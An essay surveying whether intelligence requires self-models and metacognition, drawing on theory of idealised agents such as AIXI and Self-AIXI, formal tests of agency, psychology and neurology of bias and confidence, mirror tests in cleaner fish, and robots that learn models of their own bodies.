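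Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a man playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. He never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI itself is not, so none of them can contain it. AIXI could learn that smashing the box that holds its hardware is followed by zero reward forever, but in all its hypotheses it would still be outside the box, choosing its next action.

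Within the theory, AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that high intelligence requires a self-model. It has the greatest possible Υ but does not represent itself as part of the world. But it can do without a self-model only because it is larger than anything it has to deal with.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast AIXI with an embedded agent, which is part of its environment and smaller than it. Such an agent can't store even one complete hypothesis about the world. The guarantees that AIXI will act well don't cover this agent, because they assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses considered. An embedded agent also has parts that can break or work against one another, and the world it is trying to predict includes its own decisions. Demski and Garrabrant argue that these problems differ in kind from the ones AIXI solves. If so, AIXI's success without a self-model is poor evidence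 about any machine that people could build.

### Why a program that prints itself knows so little

One might suspect that an embedded agent faces a logical barrier, because a complete description of itself would have to include a description of the description, and so on. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that there is no such barrier. By his recursion theorem, for any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is some program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. Let f turn each program into one that prints the original program's text. The theorem then guarantees a program that prints its own text. Here is one in the language Python:

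```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template. The second fills the template's slot, %r, with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, in which %% becomes a single %. The program uses the same text once as an instruction and once as data. A programmer can build other abilities on this technique. Replacing print(s % s) with print(len(s % s)), and making the matching change inside the template, gives a program that prints 50, the number of characters in its own source.

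This counts as self-reference but hardly as self-knowledge. If somebody adds a comment, which Python ignores, to the end of the second line, the program still prints the old two lines. Its description of itself is now false, and no part of the program can detect this, because the description is a stored copy and not a reading of the current program. Printing it is therefore not introspection. The program also makes no decisions based on its text and has no information about whether it is working well.

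A program with a perfect description of its own code may still be unable to predict what it will do. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A program could try to predict its behavior by running a copy of itself, but the copy would run another copy, and none of them would finish.

Accurate self-knowledge can also make an agent choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and searches for a proof of a statement such as "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If it finds a proof that the $5 is worth more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

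If the agent found a proof of that statement, it would take the $5, so "I take the $10" would be false. In logic, an if-then statement with a false first half counts as true, so the whole statement would be true. The agent can work this out from its source code, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which one can prove this is itself provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

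Reasoning with probabilities does not avoid the problem. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating the expected result of taking it requires dividing zero by zero. People take the $10 without difficulty, but Demski and Garrabrant treat the question of how to formalize what they do as an open problem. An embedded agent therefore needs a way to consider actions it could predict it won't take, and more information about itself does not provide one.

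### Agents that predict their own actions

The most direct way to treat AIXI as part of its own environment is to have it predict its actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter examined this version, joint AIXI, in an environment where each signal the agent receives is a copy of its last action. They proved that its predictions can fail to converge on even this simple pattern if an adversary picks the actions. After a standard adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to one, it does learn every deterministic environment. But joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce the sequence an adversary would, so the failure that researchers usually assume remains unproved.

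Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, gave self-prediction a more specific job. Their agent, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. It considers many candidate policies as well as many environments, and values an action a as follows:

value of a = Σ ω(π) × w(μ) × Q(π, μ, a), summed over all policies π and environments μ

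The weights ω(π) and w(μ) are the probabilities that the agent's policy is π and that the environment is μ. Q(π, μ, a) is the expected reward if the agent takes action a now and follows policy π afterwards. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value and then uses that action as evidence about its policy. A chess player could similarly evaluate a move by asking how the game would go if she then played as she usually does. As she noticed herself choosing better moves, she would come to expect better play from herself, which would improve her next evaluation.

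Catt and colleagues proved that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's performance and AIXI's shrinks to zero over time. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among its candidate policies. It also assumes a technical condition about actions the agent would not normally take, which they conjectured would hold except in exotic cases. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind the proof are unjustified. It proposes that the agent occasionally act at random, which allows a proof of approximate optimality without those assumptions. In small experiments, Catt and colleagues found that a practical approximation of Self-AIXI beat one of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

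Self-AIXI cannot evaluate an action without its self-model. AIXI reaches the same standard without one by searching through every possible future, so self-prediction and search are substitutes. On a real machine, search takes a lot of computation, and a system can avoid some of it by reusing what it has learned about its own behaviour. This gives some reason to expect capable machines to develop self-prediction, but it does not show that they need it.

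Self-AIXI still assumes that its policy and its environment are independent, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, so it can't learn anything about its environment from what it learns about itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and they predict their own actions and everything else together.

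This makes a difference when others resemble the agent. Suppose that it plays a prisoner's dilemma against what may be a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent. Then:

- cooperating is worth 3p on average;
- defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p).

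Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will therefore cooperate, and two such agents get 3 points each. Standard game theory recommends defection, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and two players who follow this advice get 1 point each. Philosophers still dispute which way of reasoning is rational.

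Meulemans and colleagues also show that a preference for simple hypotheses leads agents to expect such similarities. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, because the description has to include the program only once.

All of this depends on the grain of truth condition, which requires the agent to start by assigning some probability to the universe it actually lives in. The condition is hard to meet when several agents predict one another. Meulemans and colleagues rely on reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and that answer at random wherever a definite answer would create a paradox. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies the same device to Self-AIXI. These agents still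 have unlimited computing power, so the results don't account for the computing limits that make self-knowledge hard for real agents. They do suggest that a self-model is most useful when others resemble the agent or are trying to predict it, and much less useful in a single-player game such as solitaire.

### Does competence require an internal model?

Another group of theorems assumes that an agent succeeds and tries to prove that something inside it must correspond to the world. The earliest well-known example is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator responds to a system's state s with a response r, and s and r together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby called a regulator good if its outcomes varied as little as possible.

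Suppose a regulator responds to the same state of a system in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could reduce the variation in outcomes by always producing whichever outcome was already more common. The best regulator therefore produces the same outcome whenever the system is in that state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one. Its response is then a function of the state, as when a thermostat assigns a heater setting to each temperature. Conant and Ashby called this function a model of the system.

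That is a very weak sense of "model". If one response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response qualifies as a model of the system. The regulator has access to the state, so it doesn't have to remember or predict anything. A heating system that reliably keeps a house at freezing point also meets the definition, because the definition requires only little variation, not success.

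In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a repair in which the regulator has to store information before it learns its task. If the possible tasks are varied enough, then of the best regulators, the one with the smallest memory has to store the probabilities of the system's states given what it has observed. This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a stronger result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They considered an agent that keeps choosing well when somebody changes its environment in many ways. They assumed that the agent's decision does not influence the other variables that affect its reward, and that the best decision depends on the values of those variables. Under these assumptions, anyone who could observe the agent's choices across all these changes could work out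 which variables cause which, and how strongly.

An agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella illustrates the method. Carrying it lowers the agent's utility by 1 and getting wet lowers it by 4, so a good agent carries it whenever the probability of rain is above 1/4. An experimenter wants to know what the agent's choices imply about how often clouds bring rain. She makes the sky cloudy, then makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when q reaches 1/10, then 1/10 + 9/10 × p = 1/4, so its behaviour implies that clouds bring rain with probability p = 1/6. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the experimenter recovers an approximate model.

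*General agents contain world models* (Richens, David Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. The probability of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes. For every goal made of up to n successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

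Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. An experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals for its next ten presses: that the door opens at most k times, or that it opens more than k times. The probability of at most 2 openings is 38%, so a good agent chooses "more than 2". The probability of at most 3 is 65%, so at k = 3 it switches to "at most 3". The switch reveals that its behaviour fits a door that opens about 3 times in 10. Doing this for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment, with an error in each probability P of at most

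√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The error is at most about 0.02 for a perfect agent when the probability is 0.3 and the goals take about a thousand steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues also proved that the method fails for agents that pursue only immediate results, because such agents can behave perfectly without revealing the environment's probabilities.

The theorem also implies a partial self-model. The recovered model covers the effects of the agent's own actions, and it covers battery charge or the position of an arm if these are among the states. Many robots have self-models of this kind. The theorem does not cover the agent's reasoning, reliability or policy, because these are not states of the environment. It also does not show that the agent stores its model separately or consults it, since an experimenter could recover the same probabilities from an enormous look-up table of good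 choices.

The switching method could in principle be extended to self-knowledge. Suppose a system can either attempt a problem and receive 1 if it succeeds, or hand the problem over and receive t for certain. A system that chooses well at every value of t will stop attempting the problem when t passes its own probability of success, so an accurate estimate of its ability can be read from its choices. Good performance would then require this self-knowledge, but only because the task rewards knowing when to hand a problem over.

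### Bennett's argument for a constructed self

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that a learner that generalises as well as possible has to construct a self. In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) starts from how to choose between rules that fit the evidence. AIXI favours the shortest rule, whereas Bennett favours the weakest, the one compatible with the most situations. If a lamp has come on whenever someone pressed a switch with the curtains closed, a rule about the switch alone is weaker than one that also includes the curtains, because it still applies when the curtains are open.

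Suppose an animal's leg moves, either because the animal moved it or because something pushed it. If the animal can do better by treating the two cases differently, even when everything else about them is the same, it must record which case it is in. Otherwise its internal state, and therefore its next action, would be the same in both. Bennett's first-order self, a minimal representation of "I did that", is the weakest statement that holds in every episode the organism caused and in none that it merely observed.

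The argument needs several assumptions:

- The organism benefits from distinguishing what it caused from what it only observed.
- Its internal language can express some statement that separates the two.
- It learns by choosing the weakest rule. Bennett's claim that this is the best way to generalise holds exactly when all possible extensions of the task are equally likely.
- For the learner to arrive at the self-statement, every rule that keeps the organism alive must imply that statement, and the statement must itself be such a rule. Even then, Bennett proves only that the learner can arrive at it.

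The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the organism benefits from telling whether it moved its leg or something else pushed it. A program that reads only its own proof has no outside influences to distinguish from its own actions. A chatbot does have a use for the distinction, because a conversation contains both its words and the user's, but developers normally mark whose words are whose in the text, so the chatbot doesn't have to construct that part of a self.

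Bennett tested his learning rule in simulations with 32 to 64 possible states. The weakest and the simplest rules differed in about 31% of tasks. When all extensions were equally likely, choosing the simplest rule reduced the odds of generalising correctly by a factor of about 8,000 on average. The theory guarantees that the weakest rule does best under that condition, so the test with unequal probabilities was more informative. In that test, the weakest rule was still close to the best, with an average loss of 0.225 bits, compared with 7.27 bits for the simplest. These results support the learning rule in small artificial worlds, but they don't show that learners usually develop selves, because Bennett wrote the causal structure into those worlds.

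Bennett also defines higher orders of self. In one of his games, a speaker sends a one-bit message to a listener who may reverse it. The speaker can first send a test bit and see the reply. A speaker who ignores the reply succeeds at most half the time, but one who uses it can always succeed. Bennett concludes that success requires a second-order self, which represents how the audience interprets the speaker. The proof shows that the speaker has to use the reply. But a two-line program could do that by reversing its message whenever the test bit came back reversed, and calling such a program a self is a choice of definition.

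### Formal tests for agency

Legg and Hutter count anything with inputs and outputs as an agent. Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a more demanding definition in *Discovering Agents* (2022). Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse looks for cheese on icy ground. It can go left or right, and sometimes slips to the other side. An experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it aimed for, and gives it time to learn this. If the mouse then starts to aim away from the cheese, it was choosing its direction based on where it would end up. A ball that happened to roll towards the cheese would not adjust in this way. Kenton and colleagues express the idea in causal graphs that show how changes to one mechanism affect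 another, and they give an algorithm for identifying agents from experimental results.

Whether a system passes the test depends on when the experimenter makes the change. A language model trained in an environment that rewarded different actions would have learned a different policy, so the model and its training process together would pass. Once the weights are fixed, the model by itself passes only if it adapts to new information while it is running. A complete table of AIXI's actions would also pass, because it lists actions for histories that reveal a changed world. The test therefore concerns how a system's behaviour depends on its effects, and two systems that pass may work very differently inside.

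In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel and colleagues argued that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference that someone has to choose. They took four properties that earlier writers had considered essential to agency: the system has a boundary with its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts. They argued that each property depends on the chosen frame.

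To describe a thermostat as a system, one has to decide whether the system includes the heater and the person who sets the temperature. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on how far back one traces their causes. One could say that its goal is to keep the room at 20°C, but one could also say that a rock's goal is to lie still. Switching the heater on may count as adapting or as following a fixed rule.

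Although agency depends on a frame of reference, some answers are better than others. Speed also depends on a frame, and two people who choose the same one can measure it and agree. Once the boundary and the goal are fixed, Kenton's test can rule out some candidate agents. The rock fails the test for the goal of lying still, because it rolls when someone tilts the ground under it and does nothing to get back to lying still. For an AI system, the boundary could enclose the weights alone, the model and its scaffold, or both together with the people who set its tasks. A model on its own may fail to pursue a goal that it pursues for hours inside a scaffold, so anyone who reports that a system is or isn't an agent has to specify which of these they tested and for what goal.

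## Evidence from people and animals

Theorems about ideal agents don't establish how the traits are related in existing intelligent creatures. Psychologists can test whether people who differ in one ability also differ in another, and neurologists can study which abilities survive when an injury destroys part of the brain.

### What a dissociation can prove

Reading is the textbook case of separable mechanisms. After a stroke, some people can pronounce invented words such as "blint" but misread irregular words such as "yacht". Others can read "yacht" but not "blint". Psychologists commonly suppose that readers have two routes from print to speech, one that applies spelling rules and one that recognises whole words, and that each group has lost a different route.

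The argument depends on both groups of patients. If patients only had trouble with invented words, those words might just be harder, and mild damage to a single system would affect them first. Patients with the opposite problem count against this explanation. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

In *What do double dissociations prove?* (2001), Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone objected that the method assumes separate modules. It relies on pure cases, patients in whom only one module has failed, and researchers need a theory of the modules to identify them. When a patient doesn't fit the theory, researchers can exclude the patient or add a module. Van Orden and his colleagues argued that research on reading had kept doing both and had never settled on a fixed set of criteria or pure cases.

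Artificial systems give another reason for caution, because their builders know how many parts they have. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system, and concludes that double dissociations in a modular system usually won't reveal its modules. Juola and Plunkett (2022), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, a conference paper first presented in 1998, obtained apparent double dissociations from a neural network with only one route and one mechanism. The network's performance varied along a bell curve, and the apparent dissociations were its tails. A neurologist who publishes only the most striking patients may be collecting tails too. (Researchers can also look for dissociations inside language models, where they can undo the damage and try again.)

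The claim that two traits are separable requires only that they can vary independently, not that each has its own module. But an ability that survives damage to an adult brain may still have needed the lost part to develop. Similarly, someone who goes deaf at forty can still speak, but a child born deaf seldom learns to speak without special teaching.

### Which errors clever people avoid

Few injuries remove only critical thinking, so psychologists have mostly studied how it varies among healthy people. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies of university students in which many well-known biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. Stanovich and West measured ability mainly by scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test.

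One of the biases was the conjunction effect. After reading about Linda, who cared deeply about social justice as a student, people tend to think it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a between-subjects design, one group judges the first statement and another judges the second, and the difference between the groups' averages measures the bias. This bias and several others, including the sunk-cost effect (continuing with a failing project because of what one has already spent), were hardly smaller among students with high test scores.

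In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that abler students did tend to avoid some biases. One was probability matching. Suppose a die has four red faces and two green ones, and someone has to guess the colour of each roll. Guessing red every time is right 67% of the time, but many people guess red on two-thirds of the rolls and green on the rest, which is right only 56% of the time. Another was belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true. In later summaries, Stanovich put the correlations between intelligence and various tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35.

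Stanovich and West explained the difference by the steps it takes to override an intuition. A person must know the relevant rule, notice that the intuition conflicts with it, and suppress the intuition while working out a better answer. Cognitive ability helps most with the last step. Someone who sees only one statement about Linda gets no hint of a conflict, so extra ability helps little. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, a summary of the group's research, accordingly limits the claim about several classic biases to between-subjects designs.

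Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side, is "virtually independent of intelligence" in these samples, according to the same summary. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told some American students that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students learned the same facts about an American car, and only about 51% thought Germany should ban it. The gap was much the same among more able students.

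The group also examined 15 issues on which opinions followed people's allegiances or circumstances. For example, people who voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. The gap was no smaller among the more able students on any of the 15 issues. This is weaker evidence of bias than the car experiment, since some people may have voted for Bush because they already believed the war had made Americans safer.

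University students also have a narrow range of test scores, which tends to shrink correlations, so the link with intelligence may be stronger in the general population. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) cites several studies in which measures of rationality correlated positively with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning. Some overlap is expected because rationality tests usually consist of unfamiliar problems. Scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively across people, and scores on AI benchmarks tend to do the same across models.

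### Life outcomes and the generality of critical thinking

If critical thinking is partly separate from intelligence, it might predict things that IQ doesn't. Butler, Pentoney and Bong gave people a critical-thinking test, an IQ test and a questionnaire about bad outcomes in their lives (*Predicting real-world outcomes*, 2017). They concluded that critical thinking predicted those outcomes better than IQ did. Butler wrote in Scientific American that this matters because people can learn to think more critically.

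Butler and colleagues found correlations with bad outcomes of −0.33 for critical thinking and −0.26 for IQ. In *Just another week in real-world science*, Brown and Ritchie (2019) calculated that with 244 participants, a gap at least this large would arise about a third of the time even if the two tests predicted equally well. Butler and colleagues had shown that adding critical thinking to IQ improved the prediction, but they mistook this for evidence that critical thinking predicted better. Brown and Ritchie also found that some of the published regression figures did not match the correlations.

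The published correlations imply that IQ alone accounts for about 7% of the variation in bad outcomes, critical thinking alone for 11%, and both together for 13%. The two tests correlated at 0.38. Each seems to measure something the other doesn't, but together they leave most of the variation unexplained.

Using a single score to measure critical thinking assumes that it is a general ability. The philosopher John McPeck rejected this assumption in *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981). He argued that thinking is always about something, and that a good reason in history may be a poor one in chemistry. In his view, someone who thinks critically about chemistry has extensive knowledge of chemistry and no additional general critical-thinking skill.

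Robert Ennis, also a philosopher, replied in 1989 that this treats several different claims as one. A general ability could exist even if fields have different standards of evidence and people rarely transfer a skill from one field to another without practice. Fields also share some principles, such as trusting a source less if it has a conflict of interest. Ennis agreed that nobody can apply such principles well without knowing the subject.

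The psychologist Daniel Willingham came closer to McPeck's view in 2007, but he relied on experiments. In one study he drew on, students read how a general captured a fortress by dividing his army and sending the parts along different roads. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without burning the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 30% of the students solved the problem, although most did once an experimenter told them the story would help. Willingham concluded that people attend to what a problem is about (armies or tumours) and need familiarity with a field to see the underlying structure of its problems.

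Teaching experiments favour something like Ennis's position. Philip Abrami and colleagues combined the results of 117 studies in 2008. Students gained most from courses that taught critical thinking explicitly and also applied it within a subject, and least from subject courses where nobody pointed out the principles. Still, those gains were mostly measured on tests taken soon after the course, and Willingham's students also did well when someone told them which idea to use. So a general principle may be easy to learn but hard to recall when it applies.

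### How well people know when they are right

Psychologists can measure a person's sensitivity separately from the accuracy of their answers by comparing their confidence in each right answer with their confidence in each wrong one. Suppose Ana gets three of five questions right. She was 90%, 80% and 60% confident in her right answers, and 70% and 50% confident in her wrong ones. Matching each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs, and in five of them she was more confident in the right answer. Her score is 5/6, or 0.83, where 0.5 would be no better than chance.

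This score still depends partly on how hard the questions are, because people can usually recognise a wild guess. In 2010, Stephen Fleming and colleagues controlled for difficulty in a study of 32 people. In each trial, participants saw two brief displays of six striped patches and said which display contained a patch with slightly more contrast than the rest. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A computer adjusted the difference in contrast for each participant so that everyone was right about 71% of the time.

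Their metacognitive scores nevertheless varied a lot. People with higher scores tended to have more grey matter in the right anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Four years later, Fleming and another team tested patients with damage to that region. The patients judged images as accurately as other people did, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. When they judged their memories, their confidence was as good a guide as other people's. The damage therefore impaired how well patients monitored the image task without impairing how well they did it, which also suggests that people monitor perception and memory in partly different ways.

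*Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* reports similar independence in healthy people. Metacognitive ability correlated at −0.03 with accuracy in a memory task and at 0.06 with accuracy in a task where people had to learn which choice paid off and notice when this reversed. Metacognitive ability in the two tasks correlated at 0.37, so people who monitored themselves well in one had some tendency to do so in the other. The data favoured no correlation with accuracy by only about three to one, and correlations of up to about 0.2 or 0.3 are within the margins of error.

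Accuracy on one task is not the same as intelligence, though. A 2018 meta-analysis by Kazuhiro Ohtani and Tetsuya Hisasaka, covering 149 samples from 118 articles, found a weak correlation between metacognition and intelligence. Metacognition also predicted academic performance among people of equal intelligence, so it doesn't seem to be just another measure of intelligence. This agrees with what *Metacognitive monitoring and metacognitive strategies of gifted and average children* calls the "mixed model", in which metacognition and intelligence overlap but neither is part of the other.

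The strength of the link depended on how researchers measured metacognition. Many studies use questionnaires about people's own study habits, but according to *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, earlier research found at best a small positive correlation between such answers and measures taken during a task. A student may sincerely report that she always checks her work and yet be poor at spotting her mistakes. Poor measurement may therefore partly explain why the average link in the meta-analysis was weak.

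### Patients who can answer but not act

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, an accountant who had a brain tumour at 35. Surgeons removed the tumour along with much of the lower and inner part of his frontal lobes. He recovered well and had an IQ of around 130. But he put his savings into a business with a partner his family distrusted, and went bankrupt. He lost one job after another. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He compared menus and seating plans and drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still could not decide.

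Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later tested EVR's knowledge of social situations. He could list possible actions, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas at least as well as other people. After listing many sensible options, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. In terms of Chai and Railton's seven capacities, he could still represent his situation and predict results but had trouble choosing among his options and learning from failure.

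Whether EVR's intelligence was intact depends on the definition of intelligence. A psychologist giving a test supplies the goal, presents one question at a time and decides when to stop. EVR had to do all this himself when he ran a business. If intelligence includes reaching goals across many kinds of task, he became less intelligent, though his test scores didn't show it.

Some tests detect such losses. In 1995, John Duncan, Paul Burgess and Hazel Emslie examined three patients with frontal damage and IQs of 125 to 130 on the conventional scale, which relies partly on knowledge acquired earlier in life. The patients scored at least 20 points lower on a test of fluid intelligence. This makes a high conventional IQ weaker evidence that problem-solving survived, though it doesn't prove that EVR had the same loss.

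Cases of brain damage in early childhood show why adult cases can't settle the developmental question. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Like EVR, they scored normally on standard tests of mental ability but could not manage their lives. They also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems. EVR could still reason about such problems, apparently because he had acquired the necessary knowledge before his brain was damaged. With only two patients, differences in upbringing might explain part of the contrast, though both came from stable homes.

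Other brain injuries take away the impulse to act. In 1984, Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients with damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, which lie deep in the brain and help to start actions. Left alone, the patients did almost nothing and seemed to have few spontaneous thoughts. They were not paralysed, and when someone prompted them, they became active and showed normal intellectual ability. These cases are closer than EVR's to a loss of agency with problem-solving intact, although the patients relied on other people to give them problems to solve.

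### Paralysis without knowing it

After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some people cannot move their left arm but insist that they can. A patient asked to clap may raise only her right hand and say she has clapped. Neurologists call this anosognosia. It often accompanies other impairments, such as ignoring everything on the left, but it can occur in people who reason sensibly about other matters.

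Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues reported in 1986 that some patients denied their paralysis but acknowledged that they had lost half their field of vision, while others showed the reverse. So a person can have an accurate self-model of one ability and an inaccurate one of another. In the 1990s, Vilayanur Ramachandran offered patients who denied their paralysis a choice between a one-handed task and a better-rewarded task that needed two hands, such as tying a shoelace. They repeatedly chose the two-handed task, even after failing at it. Their general reasoning had not corrected the mistaken self-model, and the mistake limited what they achieved.

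### A fish in front of a mirror

Researchers can look for self-recognition in much simpler brains by studying animals. In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mark test. An experimenter marks an animal's body where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal then touches or scrapes that spot on its own body, it presumably recognises the reflection as itself. Chimpanzees often pass, but most species tested fail, including monkeys and parrots.

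The cleaner wrasse is a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, injected a small brown mark, similar to a parasite, under the throats of four wrasse that had become used to a mirror. Three of them scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank, 37 times in all. None did so when the mark was transparent or the mirror was covered. The team did not conclude that the fish were self-aware, because they thought a fish might treat the reflection as its own body without any richer idea of itself.

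In an accompanying article, *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, de Waal (2019) doubted that the fish had even passed. An injected mark may irritate the skin, and rhesus monkeys, which fail the ordinary test, use mirrors to groom around a surgical implant they can presumably feel. Fish also scrape themselves without mirrors, whereas chimpanzees use mirrors to inspect their teeth. De Waal thought the wrasse resembled monkeys more than apes. He also thought it a mistake to divide animals into those with a self and those without, since a monkey has to know whether a branch will hold its weight.

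Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues tested these objections in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022). All 14 new fish scraped a brown mark when they could see it in a mirror. Six of them also received blue and green marks in the same way, and ignored those. When the team injected the mark about three millimetres deep, which probably hurt, fish scraped just as often without a mirror as with one. This never happened with ordinary marks, so irritation seems unlikely to explain the result.

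Gallup had a different explanation. He told Hakai Magazine that wrasse are naturally preoccupied with parasites, and that they might take their reflection for another fish and signal to it to remove one. But in the 2022 study, six marked fish that could see another marked fish through glass never scraped their throats. If scraping were a signal to other fish, these six would probably have done it too.

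Photographs provide a stronger test, because they don't copy the viewer's movements. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, showed ten wrasse pictures of themselves and of strangers before and after experience with a mirror:

| Photograph | Attacks in five minutes, before | Attacks in five minutes, after |
|---|---|---|
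| The fish itself | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| A stranger | 26.6 | 20.2 |
| Own face on a stranger's body | not tested | 2.1 |
| A stranger's face on own body | not tested | 19.0 |

The fish had evidently learned their own faces. But a fish might stop attacking a face because it recognized a familiar, harmless fish, so the team also showed photographs with a brown mark on the throat. Six of eight unmarked fish scraped their own throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with the mark, and none did after seeing one of a familiar fish with it. This is the best evidence that they connected the picture with their own bodies. However, one fish did 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three fish scraped only once.

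In the 2022 study, five of nine fish scraped a mark within two hours of first seeing a mirror. The team acknowledged that sceptics could conclude that scraping doesn't require self-recognition, and it had no matching observations of unmarked fish. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found that six of nine fish new to mirrors scraped a mark, each after it had stopped making movements that seemed to test whether the reflection copied it. They take this to mean that wrasse have a sense of self before they meet a mirror and can recognise themselves within about half an hour.

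Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) argue in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* that self-awareness needs no large brain and may go back to early vertebrates. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one species of wrasse, and the fish experiments come from overlapping teams, so replication by an unconnected laboratory would help. Kohda and colleagues say that even if the wrasse recognises itself, nobody should infer that it also has metacognition.

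### Necessity and separability in brains

If the wrasse results hold up, an animal can recognise itself without being very intelligent. A highly capable animal that cannot recognise itself would be a better test of whether intelligence requires self-awareness. Some monkeys and parrots are possible candidates, because they fail the mark test but can use a mirror to find hidden food. However, their failures are poor evidence that they can't recognise themselves, because an animal may fail when it doesn't care about the mark. The wrasse also failed when the mark was blue.

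Weak correlations between people don't refute the necessity claim either, because everyone in the studies of bias and confidence could monitor their own thinking to some extent. The correlations suggest that, within the normal range, people can differ in these abilities without a matching difference in intelligence. That supports a limited form of separability, more strongly for perceptual confidence than for critical thinking, which overlaps more with intelligence.

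Brain injuries provide more direct evidence of whether intelligence requires traits such as initiative. The cases of Laplane's three patients suggest that an adult can solve problems on request without starting much on their own. Initiative therefore doesn't seem necessary for that kind of performance, though it does seem necessary for reaching goals that nobody else sets. But all three had spent their lives before the injury exploring, choosing and learning from the results, so their cases can't show that anyone could become intelligent without doing these things. Raising a child without initiative or self-monitoring to find out would be unethical, but developers can try the equivalent with machines.

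## Self-models and self-criticism built as separate components

Engineers can build the same machine with and without a self-model, or with and without a critic, and measure the difference. A robot's model of its own body is the easiest case to check, because anyone can compare it with the body.

### Robots that model their own bodies

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot whose program had no description of how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. The program worked in a loop:

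1. The robot makes a movement and records how its body tilts. The first movement is random.
2. The program searches for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way.
3. It tries out possible movements on these candidates and picks the one whose result they disagree about most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program returns to step 2 with the new data.

Suppose two candidate models predict tilts of 10° and 11° for one movement, but 5° and 25° for another. The second movement is the better experiment, because the measured tilt will be strong evidence against at least one of the candidates. After 16 rounds, the program used its best model to search in simulation for a way to walk, then had the robot walk that way.

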